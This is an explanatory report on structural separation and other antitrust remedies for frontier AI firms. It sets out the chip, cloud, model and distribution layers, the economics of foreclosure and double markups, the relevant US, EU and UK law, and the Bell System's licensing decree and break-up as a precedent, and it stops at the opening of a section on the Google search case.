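# Structural separation and antitrust remedies for frontier AI firms

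## How the AI industry is layered and what antitrust law can order

Structural separation is a rule or order that bars a company in one layer of an industry from owning a business in another. In 1906 the United States Congress barred railways from hauling most goods they had produced themselves, so that a railway with its own coal mine would have less reason to deny wagons to other mines. In 1933 it separated deposit-taking banks from investment banks. Some lawyers and campaigners now want similar rules for frontier AI firms, which train AI models at or near the leading edge of capability, and for the larger companies that supply them, resell their products and own parts of them. The usual legal route is antitrust law (called competition law in Europe), the statutes and court decisions against monopolies, cartels and harmful mergers.

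### The four layers and their owners

An AI product reaches its users through four layers of supply: chips, cloud computing, models and distribution.

Chips are the specialised processors that train and run models. Nvidia, the dominant supplier, reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year. Google and Amazon design competing processors, the TPU and Trainium respectively. InterCapital lists both among the main sources of computing for Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

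Cloud companies fill data centres with these chips and rent out the capacity. The three largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. SpaceX, the rocket company, also began renting out capacity after it took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in early 2026. Anthropic has signed for capacity in SpaceX's Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centres, in addition to up to five gigawatts from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom.

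OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic built their businesses in the model layer. Google, Meta and SpaceX also train their own models. Amazon and Microsoft, the two big cloud providers that started out mainly by backing other firms' models, now train their own too. Amazon's models are named Nova. Microsoft released seven models under the name MAI in June 2026, according to 陆 (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, an article in the Chinese business daily Yicai.

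Distribution means the channels through which a model reaches users: search engines, phones, browsers, messaging apps, and the repositories from which developers download models. Business customers increasingly get models through the cloud. Cloud marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue rose from 11% in 2023 to about 44% between January and September 2026, according to the company's prospectus, as cited in Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026). Companies from other layers have been acquiring distribution channels. SpaceX paid $60 billion in stock for the developer of the coding tool Cursor, according to TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* (2026). Nvidia has agreed to pay almost $13 billion for Hugging Face, the main repository of open models, according to Bologa's *AI Antitrust* (2026).

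The four layers are a simplification. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also counts power, cooling and broadband networks in AI's physical supply chain, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that policy built around chips, cloud and models alone is too narrow. The chip layer is itself divided, since Nvidia, Google and Amazon design processors that TSMC of Taiwan manufactures. But competition disputes so far have mostly concerned the links between these four layers.

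The companies also invest in one another. Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg's account of the final prospectus of November 2026. Amazon also owns roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI at the end of 2025, according to Game Industry Library (2026), which summarises a Microsoft quarterly filing. That share has probably shrunk because OpenAI has since raised more money. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. If Microsoft bought none of it, that round alone would reduce its stake to between 23% and 24%.

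Nvidia's holdings are harder to put in percentages. It spent $58.1 billion on AI companies' stock in nine months, nearly twelve times as much as a year before, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In late 2025, Nvidia committed $10 billion to Anthropic and Microsoft committed $5 billion (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia committed another $10 billion when Anthropic went public, according to *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026). It also has shares in SpaceX and the chip maker Intel, and *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) describes talks in August 2026 over a guarantee of up to $120 billion for a data centre that OpenAI would lease.

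| Company | Chips | Cloud | Models | Distribution | Stakes in other AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Google Cloud | Gemini | Search, Android | 13.4% of Anthropic, per Lichtenberg |
| Microsoft | Custom silicon | Azure | MAI | Windows, Bing, Copilot | About 27% of OpenAI in December 2025, per Game Industry Library; Anthropic and Mistral, per 陆 |
| Amazon | Trainium | AWS | Nova | AWS marketplace | 14.6% of Anthropic, per Lichtenberg; about 5% of OpenAI, per Insider Monkey |
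| Meta | Own designs, plus bought chips | Own data centres | Llama and later models | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | – |
| Nvidia | Market leader | Finances others' sites | Nemotron | Hugging Face (purchase agreed) | OpenAI, per OpenAI; Anthropic, per Fortune; SpaceX and Intel, per Dina |
| SpaceX | Buys chips | Colossus 1 and 2 | Grok | X, Cursor | – |
| OpenAI | Design project with Broadcom | Mostly rents | GPT | ChatGPT | – |
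| Anthropic | Uses suppliers' chips | Mostly rents | Claude | Own apps, three big clouds | – |

Google has a substantial business in every layer. Microsoft comes close, and its *Form 10-K* (2026) describes its AI offerings as spanning "every layer of the technology stack". Economists call it vertical integration when one company owns two or more layers. OpenAI and Anthropic are strong in models and in their own apps but depend on computing power rented from other companies.

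A stake is a weaker tie than ownership, and all of Amazon's and Google's Anthropic stock is non-voting. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that belongs to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a trust of financially disinterested outsiders generally elects the majority of the board. But a supplier of scarce computing has leverage even without votes. Anthropic told investors that its cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

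### Why owning two layers can hurt rivals, and why it can help customers

Bologa quotes Gail Slater, former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, as worrying that a dominant cloud company could favour its own AI products through pricing, bundling or better access to computing. This is called foreclosure, where a company uses its control of one layer to deny or worsen rivals' access to inputs or customers in another.

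In a hypothetical example, a company owns a cloud and also sells its own AI model. A rival lab sells $200 worth of AI services using computing rented from that cloud, which earns the owner a $30 margin. If the owner refuses to serve the lab, the lab has to leave the market and the owner loses the $30. But if 40% of the lab's sales, or $80, then move to the owner's model, on which it earns a 50% margin, the owner gains $40 and ends up $10 better off.

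Whether foreclosure is profitable depends on the share of the rival's customers who switch to the owner's model. At 30%, the owner gains the same $30 that it gives up; below that, it earns more by renting to the rival. So the threat is greatest where the owner's model is the closest substitute for the rival's and the rival cannot rent elsewhere. If a lab can move to another cloud within a month, the owner loses the $30 and the lab loses few customers. This is one reason why Anthropic's use of several suppliers matters, and why a general shortage of computing makes foreclosure more plausible.

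Two features of the real industry push against outright refusal. The rents are enormous. Anthropic has committed to spend at least about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, Lichtenberg reports, and 陆 puts Microsoft's revenue from its commercial agreements with OpenAI at $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, perhaps 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. The other is the shareholdings themselves. Suppose, in the example, that refusal also wipes out $50 of the rival's profit and that the cloud owner holds 14% of the rival. It loses another $7 through its own shares, and its gain shrinks from $10 to $3. (The same shares also give it less reason to compete hard against the rival on price, which is a different worry and an equally old one.)

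But an owner can foreclose a rival without refusing to supply it. It can put the rival at the back of the queue for new chips, or charge it a little more, and still keep most of the rent. Anthropic warns of roughly this in its prospectus, saying that the clouds may put their own computing needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". It adds that the clouds can see its prices and commercial terms on the platforms they run. Such treatment would be hard for an outsider to detect and for a court to tell from ordinary rationing.

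The argument against separation is that one owner can be better for customers than two. Its simplest version is the double markup, which the economist Joseph Spengler described in 1950. Suppose customers buy Q = 12 − P units of an AI service at price P, and production costs nothing. One monopolist sells computing to a second monopolist, which sells the finished service.

The seller of the service pays a price w for each unit of computing and picks the P that maximises its profit, (P − w)(12 − P). That price is (12 + w)/2, at which it sells (12 − w)/2 units. The computing monopolist foresees this and picks w to maximise its own profit, w(12 − w)/2, which gives w = 6. The final price is then 9, and customers buy 3 units. The computing firm earns 18 and the service firm 9, for a joint profit of 27.

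If the two firms merge, the markup on computing is no longer a cost. The integrated firm maximises P(12 − P), so it charges 6 and sells 6 units, for a profit of 36. Customers' surplus, the difference between what they would have paid and what they did pay, rises from 4.5 to 18. Separate owners did worse because each added a markup without considering how it reduced the other's sales. Structural separation could reverse these gains, since an order that splits the integrated firm could raise the price from 6 to 9.

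The double markup arises in AI only to the extent that firms in both layers have market power and computing is sold at a simple per-unit price. If many labs competed to sell the service at cost, they would pass the computing monopolist's price of 6 on to customers unchanged, and a merger would have no second markup to remove. Even where both layers have market power, the companies can avoid the double markup without a common owner by agreeing on other pricing terms. A lab that owes its cloud a minimum sum "regardless of actual usage", as Anthropic does to both Google and Amazon, pays nothing extra for another unit of computing until it has used up what it has already bought. Until then, it can price its service as though computing were free at the margin, much as an integrated firm would.

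*Contested Ground* (2025), a consultancy paper, finds the upstream layers of AI supply more concentrated than the downstream ones and leaves open whether companies integrate for efficiency or to control inputs. A company can have both motives. AIgazine, a trade publication, credits Google's presence in all four layers with a lower cost per AI task and less dependence on outside suppliers, but a rival that rents from Google Cloud might describe the same facts as a threat. The integrated monopolist in the example still charges 6, whereas competition would drive the price to zero. The economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, whom Bologa cites, argue that market power in AI both lowers wages for the workers whom AI displaces and raises the price of the AI.

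### What an authority can order

Structural separation would require a company that owns both a cloud business and a frontier lab to give up one of them, and would normally stop it from buying back into that business later.

Divestiture is the forced sale or spin-off of a business or shareholding. Authorities use it to carry out a separation, but also for smaller remedies, such as making a cloud company sell its minority stake in a lab. Such a sale would leave the supply contracts in place, so Amazon could sell all its Anthropic shares and still rent computing capacity to Anthropic and resell its models.

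A horizontal break-up splits a company into rivals within the same layer, such as one cloud provider into two. In 2009 the UK's competition authority ordered BAA, which ran Heathrow and six other British airports, to sell Gatwick, Stansted and one of its two big Scottish airports, so that airports would compete for airlines. Public debate about "breaking up Big Tech" often confuses horizontal break-ups with separation, though the two address different problems. A horizontal break-up would let a rival lab choose between two competing clouds, even if each cloud still owned a lab.

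A conduct remedy leaves ownership intact and forbids or requires certain behaviour. For example, an authority might order a cloud provider to offer outside labs the same prices and priority as its own lab. An access remedy is a conduct remedy that makes a company share an input, such as data or a platform, with rivals. Some conduct remedies come close to separation. BT, the former British telephone monopoly, still owns Openreach, which runs most of the country's fixed network. Since a 2017 agreement with the regulator, BT has had to run Openreach as a distinct company with its own board.

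The usual argument for structural separation is that it removes a cloud provider's motive to disadvantage rival labs. A provider that doesn't own a lab gains nothing when one fails, so nobody has to audit its queue for chips. A conduct order leaves that motive in place, and a regulator must spend years policing a company that knows its own systems better than the regulator does. The argument for conduct orders is that they preserve any benefits of integration, and that an authority can amend an order that turns out badly much more easily than it can reverse a break-up.

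### The law behind the orders

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the foundation of US antitrust law. Section 1 forbids agreements between separate companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing and market-sharing among rivals outright and judge most other agreements by their effects. A pact among AI firms to slow their work would have to comply with Section 1, whatever the firms' motive.

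Section 2 forbids a company to monopolise a market or attempt to. Size and high prices alone do not break the law. The government has to prove both monopoly power and conduct that excludes rivals by some means other than a better product. Section 2 is of limited use against the refusal in the worked example, because the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that even a monopolist generally has no duty to deal with its rivals, apart from narrow exceptions. Judges who find a violation may order a break-up, but they rarely do. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the core of the monopoly case against Microsoft but threw out the order to split the company in two. The European Union's counterparts are Article 101 of its founding treaty, on agreements, and Article 102, on abuse of a dominant position.

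Under merger control, authorities review acquisitions and some minority stakes for harm to competition, usually before the deals close. In the United States, section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 covers the purchase of any part of another company's stock where the effect may be to lessen competition substantially, with an exception for purely passive investment. The UK can review a deal that gives the buyer "material influence" over the target's policy, a lower bar than control. The EU requires a lasting change of control, which a non-voting stake of 14% would not ordinarily bring about. It also sets turnover thresholds, although sales are a poor measure of a business's importance when its value comes from the people and companies that depend on it. Normally at least two of the companies need EU-wide sales above €250 million, Bologa notes, and Hugging Face, with annual revenue of about $150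 million, falls short. Nvidia has gone to court over an EU review of its acquisition of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up that was also below the threshold.

The newest laws let authorities regulate designated companies without first proving an abuse. Under the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity if it has substantial and entrenched market power there and a position of strategic significance. The CMA can then set conduct requirements for that company. After a further investigation, it can impose remedies that go beyond conduct requirements, including divestiture.

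The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 relies more on fixed numbers. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it meets a size threshold and runs a core service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The size threshold is either EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. The Act's list of core services includes search engines, browsers, operating systems, messaging, virtual assistants and cloud computing. The list as enacted did not include AI models, so the law reaches them mainly through the listed services that distribute them. Gatekeepers must follow fixed rules, including a ban on ranking their own products above rivals'. Structural orders are a last resort, available only after systematic breaches, meaning at least three findings of non-compliance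 within eight years.

### The shackled Leviathan

All of these laws let a state restrain a powerful company. *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, offers a useful model of good restraint, based on states. It argues that liberty grows in a narrow corridor between a despotic state, which is strong and answers to nobody, and an absent one, which is too weak to keep order or build roads. The book calls the state in this corridor a shackled Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. It is strong enough to act, but a strong society holds it in check, and each becomes more capable as it contends with the other. By analogy, a shackled company would be able to build difficult things, but courts, regulators, rivals, customers and its own staff could stop it from abusing that ability. The analogy is imperfect because a company can go bankrupt or move abroad in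 a way that a state cannot, and because companies are often restrained by a government that may itself need restraint.

The picture adds to the arithmetic by showing that weakness is a failure too. The integrated firm that sells six units at a price of 6 can also push a rival out of the market, and the computing, staff and money that make a frontier AI firm a concern are also what it would use to develop AI safely. So which restraints limit a company's power without destroying its useful capacity?

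## The Bell System: what restriction and break-up did to a research monopoly

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T owned most of the US telephone network, the factories that equipped it and the world's leading industrial laboratory. It headed a group of companies called the Bell System. Between 1949 and 1984, the US government made AT&T license its patents and keep its data business separate, and finally broke it up. Economists have since measured how the licensing and the break-up affected innovation, so this is the best documented precedent for separating AI firms, as well as the closest.

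In 1974 AT&T's local operating companies provided more than 85% of local telephone service, its Long Lines division had about 85% of the long-distance market, and its manufacturer, Western Electric, sold 82% of telephone equipment, according to Watzinger and Schnitzer's *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022). AT&T had a million employees, and its revenue was a larger share of the US economy than Apple's was in 2020. Its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system.

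AT&T's power over rivals came from its local lines. Another company could build a better telephone or a cheaper microwave link between two cities, but could not sell it unless a Bell operating company agreed to connect it.

### The 1956 decree: free patents, same owner

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing manufacturers. The Defense Department objected. Bell Labs had helped develop the Allies' radar, and Bell operated the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1952 the Defense Department helped AT&T get the lawsuit frozen because of the Korean War (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, 2017). The Secretary of Defense later wrote to the Attorney General that severing Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

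The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept. Its terms resembled a list of concessions that AT&T had submitted in 1954. AT&T had to license its 7,820 existing patents free to almost anyone who applied, and its later patents at reasonable royalties. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. But AT&T kept Western Electric, and the operating companies went on buying from Western Electric. A congressional subcommittee later called the decree "devoid of merit".

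Watzinger, Fackler and their co-authors measured the effect of the free patents by counting how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's old ones. An inventor who builds on a free patent still has to cite it. They took 4,533 Bell patents published before 1949, so that the lawsuit could not have influenced what Bell chose to patent. They matched these with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same technology class, year and number of earlier citations.

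The Bell patents and the comparison group drew citations at about the same rate until 1954. From 1955, as news of the likely settlement spread, the Bell patents drew more. Over the next six years they averaged about 0.135 citations each per year from other companies, 17% more than the 0.115 expected from the comparison group. If this increase held for all 7,820 patents, it amounted to roughly 940 extra citations. Individual inventors and young, small companies produced about 70% of the increase.

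Almost none of the increase came from telecommunications equipment, the market at issue in the lawsuit. A manufacturer could now copy Bell's telephone without paying for the patents, but Bell's operating companies still would not connect the copy. The free patents were useful in fields such as measuring instruments and audio equipment, where Bell had no control over the customers.

The effect of the free patent licences is hard to isolate because the decree also kept Bell out of other markets. A start-up making instruments, for example, received both free technology and an assurance that Bell would never enter its market. Four large companies help to separate the two effects because they received the same assurance but were outside the free-licence scheme. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already had licensing deals with Bell, and ITT had a patent pool with it. Watzinger and colleagues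 found no increase in these four companies' citations, so the licences were probably responsible for the increase elsewhere, although a giant like General Electric may have been less afraid of Bell's entry than a start-up was.

The size of the effect is less certain than where it occurred. An earlier draft, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, put the rise in citations at 7%. The version that Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues published in 2020 also found a lasting gain, and only outside telecommunications. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) values the extra patents at up to $5.8 billion, but this is an upper bound because it assumes that nobody would have made the citing inventions without the free licences.

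Inventors also needed instruction as well as permission to use a technology. AT&T had begun licensing the transistor in 1952, four years before the decree, and it ran symposia to teach licensees how to make and use it. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, found that the transistor spread much faster after the licensing and teaching began.

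Bell Labs remained well funded under the decree, and its staff grew from 6,000 in 1950 to 15,000 in 1965. Regulators set AT&T's prices to cover its costs plus a return on its capital, so telephone customers paid for the research whether or not it produced a profitable patent. However, AT&T moved its research towards telecommunications, the only business the decree still allowed it.

### The Computer Inquiries: a separate subsidiary, then conduct rules

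The decree's boundary around telecommunications became unclear once computers began exchanging data over telephone lines. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated interstate telephone service, spent two decades on the problem in three proceedings called the Computer Inquiries.

In Computer I, which opened in 1966, the FCC tried to distinguish computers that ran the network from computers at the ends of the lines, as Cannon (2003) explains in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*. Telephone companies other than AT&T, which the decree still bound, could sell data processing only through a separate company.

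Engineers soon built machines that did both jobs, so in its 1980 Computer II decision the FCC classified services instead. A "basic" service carried a customer's information unchanged, while an "enhanced" service did more, such as storing or processing it. AT&T could sell enhanced services only through a subsidiary with its own staff, accounts and equipment, which had to obtain network capacity on the same terms as its rivals. The FCC called this structural separation. AT&T still owned the subsidiary, much as BT owns Openreach, so it still gained when a rival failed, but the separate accounts and staff made favouritism easier to detect.

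Computer III, which opened in 1985, kept the two categories but dropped the subsidiary requirement. The FCC now thought that duplicating staff and equipment cost more than the protection was worth. Telephone companies could run data services inside their main business if they gave competitors comparable connections to the network. In 1990 and again in 1994, a federal appeals court found that the FCC had not adequately justified the change.

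Nobody has tested the effects of the Computer Inquiries with studies comparable to the patent studies. Cannon, who worked at the FCC, concludes that the Inquiries contributed to the internet's success. His conclusion is plausible because an early internet provider could buy ordinary telephone lines and sell a new service over them without first persuading the telephone company that the service was a good idea.

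### The 1984 break-up

In November 1974 the Justice Department sued again, alleging that AT&T had refused to connect rival long-distance carriers and rival equipment, and had steered its operating companies' purchases to Western Electric. William Baxter, the antitrust chief who took over the case in 1981, blamed regulation for much of this. Because regulators capped what AT&T could earn on local calls, the company had a reason to exclude rivals from neighbouring markets and take its profits there. On this theory, a regulated monopoly should not own businesses in competitive markets.

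The two sides settled on January 8, 1982. AT&T gave up its 22 local operating companies, which became seven independent regional companies on January 1, 1984, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Restructuring the U.S. Domestic Telephone Industry* (1984). AT&T kept Long Lines, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. It was also freed from the 1956 ban on other businesses and could now sell computers. Charles Brown, AT&T's chairman, later called divestiture the "least worst" of the alternatives in *Questions and Answers with the Three Major Figures of Divestiture* (Baxter, Brown and colleagues).

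The split between local service and everything else was a structural separation. Dividing the local business into seven regional companies created little competition, although it looked like a horizontal break-up, because each company kept a monopoly in its own territory. The decree also had many conduct rules. The regional companies had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their lines, and they could not manufacture equipment or, at first, offer long-distance service. Harold Greene, the judge in the case, added other rules, including a seven-year ban on AT&T offering electronic publishing over its own lines, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *AT&T Breakup*. He then spent years ruling on requests for exemptions. Separation is supposed to spare the authorities this sort of supervision, but here it did so only partly.

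Rivals gained customers quickly. Western Electric's share of the operating companies' equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. The number of firms making telephone and telegraph apparatus rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

Watzinger and Schnitzer measured the break-up's effect on innovation by comparing patenting across narrow technology groups that patent offices use to classify inventions, such as "data switching networks". They counted a group as exposed to the break-up if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. They compared the 232 exposed groups with 6,144 others from the same broader subclasses. Patenting in the two sets moved in parallel until the settlement. From 1982 to 1990, US inventors filed 19% more patents a year in the exposed groups than expected from the comparison groups (95% confidence interval: 7% to 31%), or about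 1,065 additional patents a year.

Companies outside the Bell System produced the whole gain. About 63% of it came from firms that had already held patents, most of them in the same subclass, which suggests that capable rivals already existed but lacked customers. The work also became more varied, as inventors filed patents in about 7% more of the narrow subgroups.

The break-up had mixed effects on Bell's patenting. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared Bell and its successor companies with a weighted blend of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that had tracked Bell's patenting before 1982. Bell and its successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the blend, a drop of 24% relative to Bell's earlier average. But on a similar comparison, they produced about 16 more patents a year in the most-cited tenth of their field, a rise of 37%.

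One explanation is that a monopolist gains little from an invention that replaces its own products. A Bell Labs engineer built an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared that people would telephone less if they expected a recording. Once rivals could sell such inventions, suppressing them no longer protected AT&T's revenue.

### How far to trust the numbers

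Companies facing new competition may file more patents without inventing more. Spending on research and development suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, since it rose from about 4% of sales to about 6% in 1983 among telecommunications companies outside the Bell System. Computer II and software patents both arrived just before the settlement, so they may also explain some of the increase in patenting. But when Watzinger and Schnitzer excluded software and data patents, their estimate of the increase fell only from 19% to 16%.

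These results could still be biased in two ways. If engineers moved from the comparison fields into telecommunications, patenting would fall in those fields as it rose in telecommunications, and the gap would overstate the amount of new invention. IBM also makes up nearly half of the artificial Bell, and the Justice Department dropped a long-running antitrust case against IBM on the day it settled with AT&T. If that relief led IBM to patent more, Bell's 24% drop is overstated.

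The Bell break-up is a single case. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar rise, of about 15%, in oil-related patents after the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, which is reassuring, but two cases are still limited evidence. The gains also did not all stay in the United States. The country had a $1.1 billion trade surplus in telecommunications equipment in 1978 and a $2.6 billion deficit by 1988.

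The 17% figure for licensing counts citations to Bell's old patents, while the 19% figure for the break-up counts new patents in whole fields, so the two are not directly comparable. For the 1956 decree, a closer equivalent to the break-up figure is a rise of about 25% in patent applications in subclasses that contained a freely licensed patent. That comparison is still rough, because those subclasses had already been drawing more than four times as many applications as the others. The studies show that free licences produced gains where Bell did not control the customers, but that in telecommunications, where it did, large gains came only after the operating companies had a different owner.

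### The Defense Department's objection

The Department of Defense opposed the second lawsuit, as it had the first. In a 1981 study, it argued that national security required the Bell System to continue as a regulated monopoly, with a single organisation to plan and run the national network. It predicted that splitting local from long-distance service would do substantial harm. AT&T offered the study in court as an admission by the government against its own case.

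Greene held a hearing on how the Defense Department had produced its study. In his ruling, *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (Greene, 1981), he found that AT&T had not written the study but had supplied almost all of its technical material. Nobody at the Defense Communications Agency seemed to have the skills to check that material, and the agency had not approached any telecommunications company that favoured a break-up. Greene admitted the study anyway, because the department had sincerely held its view since at least 1956, but he gave it less weight than he would have given an independent one.

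Baxter resisted the pressure to drop the case, and the government then had to rebuild some of the coordination that common ownership had provided. The decree required the regional companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. President Reagan created an advisory committee of telecommunications executives in 1982, and a joint government-industry centre opened in 1984. The Defense Department had been right that somebody needed to plan across the whole network, but too quick to assume that this had to be one company. However, no study comparable to the patent research shows how well the replacement performed.

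### Did the break-up ruin Bell Labs?

AT&T's research and development budget grew from about $2 billion at the 1984 break-up to about $2.7 billion in 1988, according to a 1989 magazine article that Watzinger and Schnitzer quote. Work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990 later won four Nobel Prizes. Bell Labs is now much smaller and belongs to Nokia, the Finnish equipment maker. People who oppose breaking up technology companies often blame the break-up for this decline, but the early record doesn't support a simple version of that claim.

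Most of the damage to Bell Labs came later. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the Labs had shrunk considerably but still had about 1,500 scientists doing basic research. In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business and most of the Labs as Lucent. Lucent lost $11.9 billion and cut 30,000 jobs in its 2002 fiscal year, according to The Vindicator's *Bell Labs struggles to regain its glory*. It merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and soon afterwards the Labs did almost no basic physics. Dick Slusher, who worked there for 41 years, told Physics Today in *The Bell Tolls for Bell Labs* that for 30 years the instruction was to do good physics, then to help the company, and finally to find work that outsiders would fund.

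The case against the break-up is that it made the Labs' funding less secure. Before 1984, local telephone companies with captive customers helped to pay for the Labs. Afterwards the Labs depended on what AT&T could earn in competition, and AT&T was not very good at competing. Time's *Like Building Refrigerators* makes this connection. The break-up also later gave AT&T one of its reasons for spinning off Lucent. The regional companies were Western Electric's natural customers, but by the mid-1990s they were preparing to compete with AT&T in long distance and did not want to buy their switches from it.

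Former researchers disagree about how much the 1984 break-up itself affected Bell Labs. On a Unix history mailing list, John Linderman, who joined the Labs in 1973, wrote that every divestiture had hurt their critical mass. Wilson (2020), in *AT&T Research*, replied that when he arrived just after the break-up, morale in his group was good and managers let people follow their interests.

The decline of Bell Labs has explanations other than the break-up. MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs*, published at the end of the 1990s, dates the decline to a management overhaul that decade and argues that the Labs had already recovered. The telecommunications crash came soon after. Laboratories also declined at companies that no court had broken up. IEEE ComSoc's *After Bell Labs* lists Xerox PARC and HP Labs among the other big research labs that have disappeared, and *Inventing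 Modern Invention* (2024) treats the rise and fall of industrial laboratories as a general American pattern.

The break-up probably ended the arrangement that had made open-ended research nearly free for AT&T. Without that arrangement, physics research could suffer when the parent company had a bad decade. But management decisions and the crash also had a large influence on when the research declined and how far. The patent study can't settle how much the break-up contributed, because its data stop in 1990 and patent counts miss much of the value of basic science.

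### What carries over to AI

The 1956 decree failed within telecommunications, which suggests that AI remedies may also fail if they share technology but don't change how rivals reach customers. If a court made Google license its AI patents for free, a start-up that reads medical scans might benefit greatly, but a company with a rival to Google's assistant would still need people to find it on Android phones.

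*When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023) argues that a break-up could help innovation today if a company controls an essential facility, uses it to exclude competitors, and competitors are ready to enter once it stops. AI easily meets the last condition. The essential facility is harder to identify, because Anthropic rents computing from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, whereas a household in 1974 had one telephone line. Nvidia's chips, or the default assistant on a phone, may be closer equivalents to that line than any single cloud.

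Baxter's theory applies poorly to AI firms because no regulator caps the price of computing. A cloud owner that wants more profit from a rival lab can usually charge it more. The owner may still want to exclude the lab if the lab's customers would switch to the owner's model, but it lacks the extra motive that price regulation gave AT&T.

Separating frontier AI firms might also bring smaller gains than breaking up the Bell System did. Much of what the break-up released seems to have been invention that AT&T had neglected because it faced little competition. Frontier AI firms already compete hard, and none of them could keep an invention secret for decades, as AT&T did with the answering machine, without a rival selling its own version.

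The largest difference between AT&T and the AI labs is who pays for research. Regulators let AT&T recover its costs and earn a return, so it could keep hiring scientists after it lost its patent royalties in 1956. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such protection and depend on outside capital, much of it from chip and cloud companies such as Nvidia and Amazon. An order barring those companies from owning stakes in labs would take away some of the labs' main investors, whereas the 1984 decree took away AT&T's captive customers. Other investors could replace part of this funding, especially now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, though perhaps not on the same terms. Google DeepMind is closer to Bell Labs because Google's older, very profitable business can support it.

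A separation order for AI would need to arrive much sooner than the Bell break-up did, since that came more than nine years after the 1974 lawsuit and ChatGPT is only four years old. The order would also not last unless it stopped the separated companies from recombining. *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 1996 Act lifted the restrictions the two decrees had imposed. The regional companies have since mostly merged into two, today's AT&T and Verizon.

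The studies also treat more innovation as a benefit. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast might see a 19% increase as a harm, and patents don't show whether separation would leave labs less able to make their models safe. If AI companies argue that it would, officials will need their own engineers to check the claim. The Defense Communications Agency did not have such engineers in 1981.

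## United States v. Google: the search remedies and their reach into AI

Unlike AT&T, which kept telecommunications rivals out by refusing to connect their equipment, Google kept rival search engines out by paying to be the default search engine, the one a phone or browser uses until its owner changes the setting. Its contracts with Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and others were worth more than $26 billion in 2021, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising.

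In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that these contracts violated section 2 of the Sherman Act. The Justice Department asked him to break Google up, partly so that it could not dominate AI as it had dominated search. He refused in September 2025. A year later Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, refused to break up Google's advertising technology business, although she had also found it to be an illegal monopoly.

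### The illegal contracts

The search case centered on how Google's contracts affected competition. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta's ruling on remedies, restates his findings. Half of all US search queries went through defaults that the contracts covered, and another 20% went through user-downloaded copies of Chrome, Google's browser. Google's share of searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, and on phones it was close to 95%.

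The contracts also deprived rivals of data. A search engine improves by recording which results people click, so an engine with few users gives worse results and then attracts even fewer users. Mehta found that Google had denied its rivals the scale to improve this way and had discouraged other companies from investing in search. Google could also raise the price of its text ads without worrying that advertisers would leave.

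Google defeated a claim by a group of states that its software for managing ad campaigns offered features for Google's own ads that it didn't offer for Microsoft's. Mehta ruled that Google had no duty to deal with Microsoft and that, in any case, the states had not shown harm to competition. A cloud company that gave its own AI model better service than a customer's would probably raise the same defence.

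### What the government wanted

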